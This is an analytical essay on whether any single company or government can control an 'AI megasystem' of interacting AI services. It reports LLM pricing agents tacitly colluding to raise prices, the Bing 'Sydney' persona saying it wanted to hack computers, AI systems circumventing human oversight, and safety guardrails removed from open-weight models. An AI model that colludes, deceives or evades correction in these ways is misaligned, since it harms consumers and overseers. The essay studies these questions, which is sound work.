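# Can anyone control an AI megasystem? The argument that no single company or government can, and the case against it

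## What an AI megasystem is and where the claim comes from

An AI megasystem is a large set of interconnected AI services whose joint behaviour differs from that of any one part. Susan Schneider, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University, and Kyle Kilian, who studies the risks of AI, introduced the idea in 2023. Schneider has since claimed that when the services belong to different organisations, no single corporation or government has the capacity or authority to control what they do together. Companies mostly test and correct their AI products one at a time. If Schneider is right, some of the most consequential behaviour of AI will fall outside the remit of any company or government.

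### Models, agents and the links between them

An AI model is a program that gets its behaviour from a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers adjust these numbers during training until the model's output comes close to the training data. Large language models (LLMs), which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, at first learned from text, and many now also handle images and speech. Training and running a model takes compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them.

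Many developers keep a model's parameters (also called weights) on servers they control and let customers use the model over the internet. These developers can change the model or switch it off for everyone at once. This is not possible with an open-weight model, because anyone with the hardware can download the weights and run a private copy. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, points out that developers have few ways to send security updates to such copies or recall a dangerous version, and that a little further training can remove the safety guardrails.

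An AI agent is a program built on a model that plans, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats. Its tools may include a web browser, a payment system or other AI services. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to change a flight. The agent sends a request to the airline's agent, which runs on a rival company's model and sends the payment to a bank's fraud-detection model for approval. Several organisations take part in this errand, and each runs only its own part of the process. *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (Schneider, 2024) gives the related example of a single app that can serve several AI networks at once, each of which does something different with the data.

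### From a newspaper article to a journal paper

The idea reached a wide public on 28 April 2023, when the *Wall Street Journal* published Schneider and Kilian's article "Artificial Intelligence Needs Guardrails and Global Cooperation". In an early 2026 interview with Nautilus, *ChatGPT Gave Out My Office Address. Then Someone Showed Up*, Schneider recalled the article's point that agents from different companies, with different objectives, would interact across the internet, and that their collective behaviour would be unpredictable even if each behaved reasonably in isolation. She also credits the article with the name "Megasystem Control Problem". She took up the idea again with Mark Bailey, a fellow of her research centre. In *The real long-term dangers of AI*, an essay on AI megasystems and freedom of thought, they urged both sides of the debate over near-term and long-term risks to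 pay attention to the harm AI may do to the human mind.

By then Schneider was also working on a broader thesis, that people and machines are joining into one or more "global brains". She had presented it in Montreal in 2022. The paper that came out of her Petrus Hispanus Lectures, given at the University of Lisbon on 25 and 27 June 2024, combines the two ideas and contains the careful version of the claim about corporations and governments.

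The paper is in the November 2024 issue of the philosophy journal *Disputatio*, but Schneider finished it on 19 January 2025, and it went online only on 20 January 2026. It therefore describes the AI of 2024. Its standard example of a strong model is GPT-4, and it describes "digital workers" that carry out whole tasks as mostly still to come.

After finishing the paper but before it appeared online, Schneider presented the claim to a general audience in "Why the AI 'megasystem problem' needs our attention", an interview with Eric Markowitz for the online magazine Big Think. She told Markowitz that losing control of a megasystem, a web of models that influence and retrain one another and even collude, is far more plausible than the danger people focus on, a single model going rogue. A megasystem is also harder to monitor, she said, because there is no single culprit.

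In that interview, Schneider was unsure whether the infrastructure for guardrails exists, but she thought people could "at least redirect" the technology. She asked for international dialogue and for interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) at the level of whole networks.

Schneider makes a weaker claim in her Nautilus interview than in the paper, which denies outright that any single company or government has the capacity or authority to control a megasystem. The interview was prompted by Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Schneider said that somebody could shut Moltbook off because it is one platform, but that agents from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google, operating across the internet and never designed to work together, would be "much more difficult to control".

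### Proprietary, hybrid and shadow megasystems

Schneider sorts megasystems first by who owns the parts. A **proprietary megasystem** consists of services that belong to one organisation. Her main example is Alphabet, whose search engine, email, documents, maps and translation each serve a different function within the larger system. She says such services work together fairly seamlessly, share resources such as databases and LLMs, and adapt to one another in real time through feedback loops. Central goals and decisions guide the whole system. A company integrates its services for profit, while a state may do so for national security, for instance to combine facial recognition with text and audio from many platforms.

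A **hybrid megasystem** forms when services that belong to different organisations interact, some of them in competition and some in cooperation. Nobody needs to have planned it. Schneider expects its behaviour to be weakly emergent, which means that it arises from the parts but is unexpected given the rules the parts follow. (Her first definition of a proprietary megasystem is loose enough to take in, "in principle", systems that emerge from proprietary services on the wider internet. Where those services have several owners, "hybrid" is the better word.)

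The third kind is the **shadow megasystem**, in which a government draws on public megasystems and its own sensor networks and supercomputers, and uses its own AI to combine the data for security purposes. Schneider names no actual case, but she reasons that states would be unlikely to ignore such valuable information. She acknowledges that she cannot tell how capable or integrated such systems are.

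A separate distinction concerns who is in charge. It belongs to Schneider's definition of a global brain, an AI system that exceeds human abilities in many respects and that meets five conditions:

- it is a complex adaptive system, like an economy, whose many parts adjust to one another and to their surroundings
- it draws on a significant amount of the internet's content
- it has many of the capacities of a human brain, such as attention, memory and prediction
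- it includes "nodes", which may be data centres, cameras, sensors or human users
- either an organisation controls it, or it has "agential" capabilities, meaning that it makes decisions, frames goals and acts on them autonomously.

Schneider calls a global brain "leashed in" if it meets the last condition only because an organisation controls it. If it has agential capabilities, it is an autonomous global brain, and its owners may be unable to predict or understand what it does. A system can meet the condition in both ways, because an organisation may frequently control a system that can act by itself or has parts that can. In the AI safety and cybersecurity sense used here, a system can be agential without having beliefs, desires or free will.

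### Which of these the claim covers

In the paper's central sentence, Schneider writes that no single corporation or government has the "capacity or authority to control the behavior of ...". Schneider gives two reasons: no single organisation owns the range of AI services on the internet, and their makers design them to compete. Neither reason applies to a system with one owner, so the claim is narrower than the discussion around it.

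So the claim does not cover a proprietary megasystem such as Alphabet's, or a leashed-in global brain, which an organisation controls by definition. It is less clear whether the claim covers shadow megasystems. One government runs the core of a shadow megasystem, but the public systems that feed it belong to others, and Schneider says only that she hopes any such megasystem is leashed in.

An autonomous global brain might escape control even if one company owned every part of it, because it could become too opaque or complex for the company to understand. Schneider sometimes fails to distinguish this danger from the one created by divided ownership. Shortly after the central sentence, she imagines people "wired" into the services of a single firm, such as Google, and warns that this may lead to megasystems beyond the control of any one person or group. Read literally, this warning covers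 much more than hybrid systems, and the argument about rival owners does not apply to a single firm's services.

### The older control problem

The fear of losing control over machines is much older than LLMs. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's classification of AI risks, *TASRA* (2023), traces it from the fiction of Samuel Butler (1863) and Karel Čapek (1920) to computer scientists such as Alan Turing. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener saw the danger in how hard it is to give a machine a purpose that matches what people actually prefer. I. J. Good added in 1966 that a machine might improve itself rapidly and repeatedly until nobody could control it.

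Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the best-known modern version of the worry that humans will lose control of a single AI system because it can outthink them in every respect. On this view, humanity may get only one chance to align such a system with human values. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, still describes the danger in these terms, as the creation of "something more powerful than us". Roman Yampolskiy takes the most pessimistic position in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), where he argues that the problem has no solution and that the best anyone can hope for is safer AI, which is still not safe enough where human survival is at stake.

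In this tradition the trouble comes from the machine's intelligence, but in a megasystem it comes from the number of parts and owners. Different organisations, often competitors, build AI systems whose aims may be incompatible. These systems then interact in ways nobody predicted, while some human users try to subvert them.

Schneider thinks a megasystem can form without any superintelligent parts. She calls today's LLMs "savant systems", far beyond people in some abilities and badly deficient in others, and thinks systems like these are enough. She accepts that a superintelligence might leave humanity only one chance. But she rejects the common assumption that AI must match the ordinary range of human abilities before it can become superintelligent, and she worries that people who wait for that milestone will overlook what is forming on the internet in the meantime.

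The two problems also call for different remedies. In February 2023 a pre-release version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced an alter ego, "Sydney", which told a *New York Times* reporter that it wanted to spread misinformation and hack into computers. The release was limited, and the company could change the chatbot's behaviour. Schneider grants that this kind of caution helps with a single system, but she says that applying it to a megasystem is like studying one bird to explain how a flock moves.

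Schneider calls another difficulty the network identification problem. AI networks share parts, some of which may belong to hidden actors, and even specialists may be unable to tell where a given network begins and ends. This difficulty has no close counterpart in the older problem, where everyone at least knows which machine is dangerous.

Like Schneider and Kilian, Critch and Russell looked beyond the single machine. In the first of their six types of risk, no single institution is primarily responsible for the harmful technology.

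### The hopeful global brain, and structural risk

Schneider took the term "global brain" from earlier writers who looked forward to one. In *World Brain* (1938), the novelist H. G. Wells imagined all of human memory available to everyone, with copies in Peru, China, Iceland and elsewhere in case of disaster. He hoped that shared knowledge would make the world more peaceful. Francis Heylighen revived the idea for the internet in 1997, and Ben Goertzel followed in 1998. They imagined the network linking its users into a single information-processing system, something like a nervous system for the planet. Goertzel expected a "global Web mind" and called the existing internet its larval form.

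Schneider keeps the earlier writers' idea of a network but drops most of their other ideas. She does not claim that the entire internet will become one intelligence, that people will upload their minds to it, or that it will be conscious. She says the earlier writers did not foresee misaligned AI, cybersecurity threats or social media bubbles, and she suspects that George Orwell may prove a better guide than Wells. But she does not think a global brain is bad in itself. Its network of sensors could warn of natural disasters and disease, though it could also let a state watch every citizen.

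Kilian has developed a different idea, structural risk, which goes back to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They observed that analysts sorted the dangers of AI into accidents and deliberate misuse, and that some dangers, such as AI destabilising nuclear deterrence, fit neither category. Kilian defines structural risks as the dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within a wider social and technical system, including chains of events, incentives and imbalances of power.

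Kilian divides them into three groups. In the first, existing social conditions make AI more dangerous, as when commercial or geopolitical rivalry pushes a developer to release a model before testing it properly. In the second, AI changes society, and his example is the influence of social media algorithms on political opinion. The third consists of feedback loops in which these two effects reinforce each other. He singles these out because they can escalate.

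Structural risk is a broader idea than a megasystem. It covers laws, markets, armies and habits of trust, whereas a megasystem consists of AI services and the people who use them. Competition between developers matters to both ideas. Kilian uses it to explain why unsafe models reach the public early, while Schneider uses it to explain why services that nobody designed to work together may end up acting as one system with no one in charge.

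## The argument, premise by premise

Schneider argues for her claim in very few words. One sentence gives the grounds, which are divided ownership and competition. The next begins with "So" and draws the conclusion. The grounds are not enough by themselves, because a government can close a factory that it does not own, and competitors can be quite predictable. The argument also needs what she writes nearby about unforeseen behaviour, and an assumption about what control involves. In full, it runs like this:

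1. The parts of a hybrid megasystem belong to different organisations, many of them competitors.
2. When the parts interact, they produce behaviour that no owner foresees.
3. To control the whole, a party needs authority over the parts, and it needs the capacity to foresee or correct what they do together.
4. No single corporation or government has both the authority and the capacity.
5. Therefore no single corporation or government can control a hybrid megasystem.

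Schneider states premise 1 outright but presents premise 2 only as something to expect. She doesn't state premise 3, so the reader has to supply it. Premise 4 is a weaker version of her central sentence, in which she claims that no single corporation or government has either the capacity or the authority. The weaker version is enough because a party that lacks either one fails the test in premise 3.

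She supports premise 2 with evidence from smaller systems. Large models have shown abilities that nobody detected in earlier versions, and in OpenAI's simulated game of hide-and-seek, two teams of AI players began to stockpile objects to gain an advantage. She thinks it would be shortsighted to rule out surprises when thousands of models interact on the internet with far more data and computing power.

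Premise 1 explains why a corporation lacks authority over the whole, since it owns only some of the parts. But governments get their authority from law, so the premise does not explain why they should lack it. The argument needs a further premise to cover governments, which is that the owners are spread over several countries, so no one state has jurisdiction over them all. Schneider mentions the US, Russia and China as competitors in AI, but she does not build this into the argument.

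Premise 2 also does not establish a lack of capacity for control. An owner might correct joint behaviour that it failed to foresee, just as a driver who cannot predict the wind can still steer against each gust. The argument therefore needs another premise, that no single party can correct the behaviour once it appears. The best support for this in Schneider's paper is the network identification problem, since it is hard to correct a system if nobody can tell which services belong to it.

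### An example: the price of a medicine

An invented example makes the premises easier to test. Four AI systems handle the trade in an allergy medicine:

- A retailer's buying agent runs on a closed model, which a US developer keeps on its own servers. The retailer has told the agent never to run out of stock.
- A supplier's selling agent runs on a Chinese open-weight model, which the supplier has downloaded to its own machines. Its instruction is to maximise profit in the long run.
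- A marketplace's matching agent pairs buyers with sellers and favours sellers whose past sales went through.
- A card network's payment service approves payments and declines those that resemble fraud.

One week the selling agent raises its price slightly as an experiment. The buying agent treats the rise as a sign of shortage and places a larger order. The selling agent treats the larger order as strong demand and raises the price again. A second supplier offers the same medicine for less, but it is new to the marketplace, so the payment service declines several payments to it. The matching agent counts these as failed sales and sends buyers back to the first supplier. Within a month the price rises from $10 to $15 a box. Nobody told any of the four systems to raise the price that far, and each one followed its owner's instructions.

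The chain of events is made up, but software does raise the price of medicines. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for over-the-counter allergy medicines at the category's five largest online retailers. Two retailers could change their prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two did so early every Sunday morning. The fastest firms reacted quickly to their slower rivals. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more. They then fitted a model to the data and estimated that competition between the algorithms raised average prices by 5%, compared with a market in which all five firms set prices at the same time. None of this required collusion. MacKay and Weinstein's law article *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms* (2022) describes a customer who pays an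 inflated price for a medicine although the sellers appear to compete.

Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* gives an example of how this can happen. Suppose competition would keep a product at $15, and a fast retailer programs its software to always undercut a slower rival by $3. If the rival charges $15, the fast retailer charges $12 and takes some of its customers. The rival gains little by cutting its price, because the software would immediately undercut it again. It does better to charge, say, $20, while the fast retailer charges $17. Both prices are now above $15, even though the two firms have never been in contact.

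The software in that example follows a fixed rule, but Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested agents that devise their own strategies. Two LLM agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own firm's sales and profits. The agents' instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no hint that they should cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices. Prices rose above the competitive level. When the instructions stressed profit alone, the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would have. When the instructions added that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. The main runs used GPT-4, and the results held up with the much newer GPT-5.2 and with firms that used different kinds of pricing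 agent.

Both studies looked at sellers competing for the same customers, whereas the medicine example has a buyer, a seller and two intermediaries. The studies show that separately owned systems can raise a price without anyone asking them to, but not that this loop would occur.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) gives mixed evidence on whether one of the owners could correct the price. The researchers simulated two sellers of identical goods. The cheaper seller got every customer, so standard theory predicts prices close to cost. Agents that set a new price every round, after seeing the full record of their rival's prices, kept prices high when they played against copies of themselves. Other agents saw only summaries of past results and revised their plans every 25 rounds. When these played against their own copies, prices moved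 towards the competitive level. Each firm can choose how to set up its own agent, so part of the remedy is within its reach. But when the researchers paired agents with different set-ups, one sometimes set a high price and the other repeatedly undercut it slightly, which could keep both prices above cost. The effect of one owner's correction therefore depends on how the other owner has set up its agent.

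### What the conclusion can mean

People have read Schneider's conclusion in different ways. Markowitz, introducing the Big Think interview, wrote that AI megasystems interact in ways "we can't predict, or stop". The MPCR Lab, in a February 2026 notice, more cautiously described the paper as exploring whether megasystems can elude traditional oversight. According to the paper's abstract, they elude "traditional AI alignment techniques", which leaves open whether new techniques could work. Only some of these readings follow from the premises alone.

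**No single party, or no one at all.** The premises concern corporations and governments one at a time, so they leave open what several could do together. The four owners in the medicine example could compare their records, find the loop and each change a setting. This would be difficult. For example, Fish and colleagues cite a law firm that advises companies to publish nothing about their pricing algorithms, because regulators might treat the information as a form of collusion. Still, the argument would show that no one at all can control a megasystem only if coordinated governance were also bound to fail. Schneider does not believe that it is. She writes that the future of the global brain "depends upon us", and she expects domestic regulation and international relations to affect how it turns out. Her later phrase "any one person or group" is careless, since a group could be an alliance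 of states.

If the premises are true today, it follows that no single party controls a hybrid megasystem today, but not that no party ever could. Companies merge, laws change and engineers build better monitoring tools, and such changes might give one party the means of control.

The fact that no one is controlling a system doesn't show that no one can, as two booksellers' prices on Amazon illustrated in 2011. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, by the biologist Michael Eisen, describes how the sellers' software priced two new copies of an out-of-print textbook. Once a day, the first seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's. A few hours later, the second seller's software set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. The two factors multiply to about 1.268, so both prices rose by roughly 27% a day. On 18 April the more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93.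 The next day the first seller's price fell to $106.23, and the second seller's soon followed, to $134.97.

Neither seller controlled the price while it was climbing, and apparently neither had foreseen the climb. Yet Eisen, an outsider, worked out both rules just by watching the page, and one seller ended the spiral alone. (That seller presumably changed its rule too, or the multiplication would have started again from the lower price.) The behaviour was unforeseen only because nobody was paying attention. An agent that revises its strategy as it goes is harder to work out from the outside, so the case for "cannot" is stronger in the medicine example than in the textbook one, but it still has to be made separately.

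**Lacks capacity, or lacks authority.** A party can have capacity without authority, or the reverse. The card network could block every payment for the medicine within seconds, but it has no right to decide what a medicine should cost. If all four owners do business in one country, its competition regulator may have the authority to investigate each of them but be unable to tell which system caused the price rise. Brookings warns that regulators would find pricing algorithms extremely difficult to police without more information about them, and that price controls require somebody to work out the "right" price. Regulators can also lack authority. Traditional antitrust enforcement does not cover the $20 and $17 prices in the Brookings example, because the two retailers never colluded.

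A single government can have nearly all the authority and still fail because it lacks accurate information, as happened in Maoist China. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi recall in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that provincial statistics there systematically exaggerated the harvests. The central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

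The conclusion follows if each party lacks either authority or capacity. As Schneider words it, every party lacks both, which is harder to defend. A government with jurisdiction over all four owners of the medicine systems would have a good deal of authority, so the argument that it could not control the megasystem would have to rest on capacity alone.

**Steering versus stopping.** Control usually means the ability to set an attainable goal and reliably achieve it. That requires steering a system, which is much harder than stopping it. A passenger who can't drive a train can still halt it by pulling the emergency cord. In the medicine example, the marketplace could break the loop and end the price rise the same day by removing the medicine from sale, though this wouldn't produce a fair price and patients might go without the medicine.

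So "cannot stop" needs the extra premise that no single party holds a part the others depend on. Open-weight models make this premise more plausible. Connor Leahy, who campaigns on the dangers of AI, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that once such systems run on hobbyists' hardware around the world, "there will be no shut-off button". The host added that a button at 90% of companies would not solve the problem if the other 10% had none. The medicine example partly supports them. The US developer can cut off the buying agent, but no developer can cut off the selling agent, because the supplier runs its own copy of the model. But the selling agent still depends on the marketplace and the card network. Leahy's description would fit better if open-weight agents traded directly with one another and needed neither. Schneider herself, who thinks people can still redirect the technology, does not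 go as far as "cannot stop".

### Does the claim prove too much?

The premises also seem to fit systems that people have long lived with. Competing owners hold the parts of a market economy, their dealings produce slumps that none of them foresees, and no single corporation or government has both the authority and the capacity to direct the whole. By the same reasoning, nobody controls the economy or the internet. Few people find this alarming, so a critic can object that the argument proves too much, and that something other than the lack of control must make AI megasystems dangerous. Schneider herself expects an advanced AI network to resemble a macroeconomic system, a flock of birds or the World Wide Web more than the Terminator.

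Farrell and Shalizi's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute lends some support to the critic's case. They treat AI as a new "social technology" beside markets and bureaucracies, which let millions of people coordinate by reducing a complex world to simple summaries such as prices. These older systems have no intentions either, though people have long talked as if they did, and they often look monstrous to those who lose out. Societies manage them with partial information. Central bankers, for example, watch a few figures such as inflation for signs of instability. On this view, it is normal in modern life for no one to be in control.

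The conclusion may be true of both AI megasystems and economies, so the objection does not refute it. The comparison is also not entirely reassuring. A contributor to the online magazine Edge describes corporations and nation states as early intelligences that have already developed goals at odds with those of their owners and the people who sustain them. But the objection does show that a system can be tolerable without a controller. To get from "no single party controls it" to "it is dangerous", a defender of the argument has to identify a feature of AI megasystems that economies lack.

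The usual reply is that shops and banks change slowly, while AI systems act, adapt and copy themselves at machine speed, and so may do serious harm before anyone can correct it. The evidence for this differs a good deal between acting, adapting and copying.

Fast action is already part of the economy. Two of the retailers in Brown and MacKay's data could change their prices within an hour, and buyers and rivals had to deal with the changes. But a runaway loop doesn't need much speed. The price of the textbook on Amazon went up only once a day, and it kept rising for more than a week because nobody at either firm was watching.

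Fast adaptation is a better candidate. In the simulations by Bichler and colleagues, older learning programs that used only their own profits took between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle near the competitive price. At one price change an hour, that is between 11 and more than 1,100 years. The LLM agents that Fish and colleagues tested, in a different simulated market, reached high prices within 300 rounds, or less than two weeks at the same pace. But pairs of older programs that could also use their rival's prices settled within 10,000 rounds, or a little over a year, and the LLMs lost most of their advantage over these. Even so, if a regulator takes months to investigate a market, the agents may have changed their strategies by the time it finishes.

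The evidence on copying is thin. The Great Simplification's *A Country of Geniuses* (2026), a podcast episode about AI at the level of Nobel-winning scientists, stresses that such intelligence can be copied and run in parallel. This forecast about very capable systems does not show that the services in a megasystem will copy themselves. No service in the medicine example copies itself, but a more ordinary kind of copying matters because thousands of suppliers could download the same open-weight model and end up pricing in similar ways.

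Another difference, according to Schneider, is that agential systems can circumvent or override human efforts. People in economies often resist control too. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes Chinese provincial officials who manipulate their economic statistics to please their superiors. Systems that resisted correction far more skilfully than people do would be worse, but that danger does not depend on divided ownership. Schneider also notes that people have built up theories of markets and ecosystems, while for AI networks "the terrain is new". This difference is real at present, but research can reduce it.

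Quick adaptation is therefore the best remaining reply to the objection. It affects capacity, because it leaves people less time to notice and correct a problem, but it doesn't affect who has authority. A government can also regulate speed. Brookings discusses one option, letting firms change their prices only once a week, though this would slow their responses to real changes in the market. Under such a rule, the selling agent could have raised the price of the medicine about four times in the month, and people would have had a week after each rise to notice. The rule would apply only to sellers within that government's jurisdiction.

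## Emergence: whether unpredictable means uncontrollable

A weekly limit on price changes would slow the selling agent in the medicine example even if nobody could foresee what price it would choose, so control does not always require prediction. Schneider's argument relies on behaviour that nobody foresees, which she calls emergent. Philosophers use that word for two very different things, and neither rules out control.

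### Weak and strong emergence

Schneider takes her definition of weak emergence from a 2006 chapter by the philosopher David Chalmers. His earlier workshop paper, *Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers, 2002), contrasts it with a stronger kind. A phenomenon is **strongly emergent** if nobody could deduce the truths about it from truths about its parts, even in principle. Consciousness is the only clear case he knows of. A **weakly emergent** phenomenon only has to be unexpected, and Schneider claims only weak emergence for AI megasystems.

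Whether a behavior is unexpected depends on the observer. One of Chalmers's examples is an operating system that becomes overloaded at around 35 users, though presumably no programmer chose that number. The first overload surprises the administrator, who can then prevent others by admitting no more than 30 users, even without knowing why the trouble starts at 35.

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) gives a stricter definition that does not depend on surprise. A state of the whole system is weakly emergent if it follows from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions but can be derived only by simulation. Predicting that state requires running the system, or a copy of it, step by step. A faster computer would get the answer sooner but would still have to run the simulation.

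His first illustration is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. These rules produce "gliders", groups of five living cells that move diagonally across the grid. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows and throws off debris for 1,103 steps before it settles in a region of 51 by 109 cells. The only known way to find this out is to run the game. Conway also proved that a grid can contain a general-purpose computer, so no procedure can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle.

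Conway's Game of Life is about as unpredictable as a system with fixed rules can be, yet parts of it are easy to control. Players have found patterns called "eaters", which destroy gliders (small patterns that move across the grid) that run into them. A player can put an eater in a glider's path without knowing when a glider will arrive.

Changing the rules of the Game of Life can contain every pattern, including those nobody has simulated. Suppose a dead cell needs four living neighbours to come alive instead of three. A cell just outside the smallest rectangle that encloses all the living cells touches at most three cells inside it, so it can never come alive. No pattern can therefore spread beyond its original rectangle.

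Bedau's second illustration is closer to a population of AI agents. Simulated creatures search for food, and their genes determine both how they respond to their surroundings and how fast they mutate. Over many generations the mutation rates fell to between about one in a thousand and one in a hundred. The researchers thought this range balanced keeping strategies that work against trying new ones. If so, creatures that suddenly lost their strategies should evolve higher rates for a while. The researchers scrambled the strategy genes of the entire population, and the average mutation rate rose sharply and later fell back. They had moved an emergent quantity in the direction they expected, though they could not have predicted what any one creature would do. But they could read and change every gene in the simulation, and nobody has that kind of access to the internet.

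Bedau's definition of emergence supports Schneider's argument better than the one she quotes, because behaviour that can only be predicted by simulation must still be simulated after it stops surprising people. Simulating a hybrid megasystem would require the rules of every owner's agents and a record of what millions of users ask them to do. No single party has these, so her premise that the owners cannot foresee the joint behaviour looks sound, though it is not yet clear how much follows from it.

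### What the parts lose

Schneider adds that when parts form a whole, they lose some of the freedom they would have had alone, which she thinks people sometimes overlook. She calls this loss "dissolvence", a term she takes from Bernard Testa and Lemont Kier. The cells of an animal cannot act as they might if they were separate organisms, and the members of a community give up liberties they would have had in a state of anarchy. In return, the whole processes information more efficiently. Schneider says dissolvence makes complex systems even harder to understand and matters for AI safety, but she does not work through an AI case.

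In the medicine example, the second supplier was free to undercut the first, but this helped it very little once the payment service and the matching agent had turned buyers away. An owner may therefore have less influence inside a megasystem than in a simple sale between two parties.

For someone who watches the whole system, dissolvence can be a help. A hundred birds that fly independently have a hundred headings to keep track of, but in a flock they nearly share one. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, make this kind of simplification part of what emergence means: a few "effective variables" replace a description of all the parts. In a flock, one such variable is

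order = |v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ| ÷ (|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|),

where each v is one bird's velocity, drawn as an arrow. The arrows cancel out if the birds fly in all directions, and the result is close to 0. If they all fly the same way, it is 1. An observer can measure this from the ground without knowing anything about how a bird decides where to turn. Nobody has yet found an equally good measure for a megasystem, and there may not be one.

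### One bird and the flock

A simulated flock also offers a test of Schneider's comparison between one chatbot and one bird. The standard simulation comes from the programmer Craig Reynolds, who described it in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* (1987). Each of his simulated birds, or "boids", follows three rules:

- avoid colliding with nearby boids
- match their speed and direction
- stay close to them.

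The boids have no leader, and none of their rules describes a flock, yet they fly together, splitting around obstacles and rejoining on the other side. Without the second rule, they form a swarm with no common direction, and without the third, they drift apart. By changing the rules, a programmer can choose whether the boids flock, swarm or scatter, even without knowing where any given boid will be in a minute.

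The simulation supports half of Schneider's remark. A boid on its own has no neighbours to avoid, match or follow, so someone watching it would learn nothing about flocking. Similarly, a developer that tests a chatbot only in conversation with people may miss what it does among other agents. But Reynolds did produce a flock from the program for a single boid, because that program included the boid's responses to its neighbours. Studying an individual can therefore reveal much about the group if the researcher includes how it responds to others. This is a reason to test AI agents in groups, as researchers have begun to do, but work on single models is still useful.

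The comparison makes control look easier than it is in one respect. Reynolds wrote the rules for every boid and could change them all at once. In a hybrid megasystem, many owners write different rules, and some agents revise their own strategies. A developer whose hosted model runs thousands of other firms' agents comes closest to Reynolds's position. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, warn that a small defect in such a widely used model can spread to everything built on it. A correction can spread the same way, as long as the model stays on the developer's servers. Network theory addresses how far a party can steer a network when it sets the rules for only some of the parts.

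### The thesis that emergence excludes control

In *When Humans Using the IT Artifact Becomes IT Using the Human Artifact*, Demetis and Lee (2018) argue that emergence puts technology beyond control. They accept that designers can control a single device, but say that devices in a large network react to one another until causality "dissipates" and the technology "cannot be controlled in a causal way". One of their examples is algorithmic trading. In an article that Futurism's *Technological Domination* quotes, Demetis adds that a market crash may come from millions of algorithmic decisions reacting to one another, with no bug in any program. Yampolskiy quotes Demetis and Lee in *On Controllability of AI*, as part of a survey of impossibility results from many fields for which he concedes he had to cherry-pick the quotations.

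If no program has a bug, there may be no single part to repair, but that does not mean outcomes have no causes. Every event in the Game of Life follows from the rules and the starting pattern, including the events that nobody can predict. In a large network, people lose the ability to trace an outcome back to its causes, but the administrator who limits the number of users does not need to trace anything.

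The argument would also fail if the emergence were strong. On Chalmers's view, nobody can deduce consciousness from the physical facts about a brain, but it still depends on the brain in a lawlike way. Anaesthetists rely on that dependence when they make patients unconscious and then let them wake.

Demetis and Lee may mean only that designers cannot make a network of interacting programs produce the results they intended. This weaker claim is much easier to accept, but it does not show that nobody can stop the network or limit the harm it does.

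*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), from the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS in Berlin, defines emergent behaviour as behaviour that nobody can deduce or explain from the individual components. The paper adds that this behaviour arises through the components' interaction, so studying the interaction might still explain it. It works through scenarios in an electricity grid and a welfare system to find countermeasures in advance.

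Kolt and colleagues start from much the same features as Demetis and Lee, including emergence, feedback loops and failures that cascade from one network to another, and conclude that governments should regulate differently. They first recommend acting early and on a large scale. Border closures, for example, do the most good at the start of a pandemic, when little is known about the disease, and may achieve nothing by the time the evidence is complete. A regulator that finds a weakness in a popular share-trading tool may likewise have to act before the harm is clear, and must reach everyone who uses the tool. Human inspectors may be too slow for that, so the researchers think automated oversight may be necessary despite its flaws. They also recommend rules that change as new information comes in, and risk thresholds suited to complex systems. They criticise the EU's AI Act for defining systemic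 risk in terms of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, which largely leaves out the surprises that complex systems produce.

The recommendations are based on comparisons with public health, climate policy and finance, and they have drawbacks. A government that acts on thin evidence will sometimes suppress something harmless. An automated overseer is also one more program in the network, and it may interact with the others in ways nobody foresaw. Still, the researchers describe a way to control a system without first predicting its behavior, and financial markets have already tried something similar.

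### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Demetis and Lee illustrate their thesis with the 2010 "flash crash", in which US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on it that September.

Share prices were already down by about 4% that day. At 2.32 pm a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 "E-Mini" contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. Its program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began to trade them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program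 sold faster. In one 14-second period these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. At its lowest point the Dow Jones Industrial Average was nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, below its previous close.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. According to the regulators, the pressure to sell eased during the pause and some buyers came back. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

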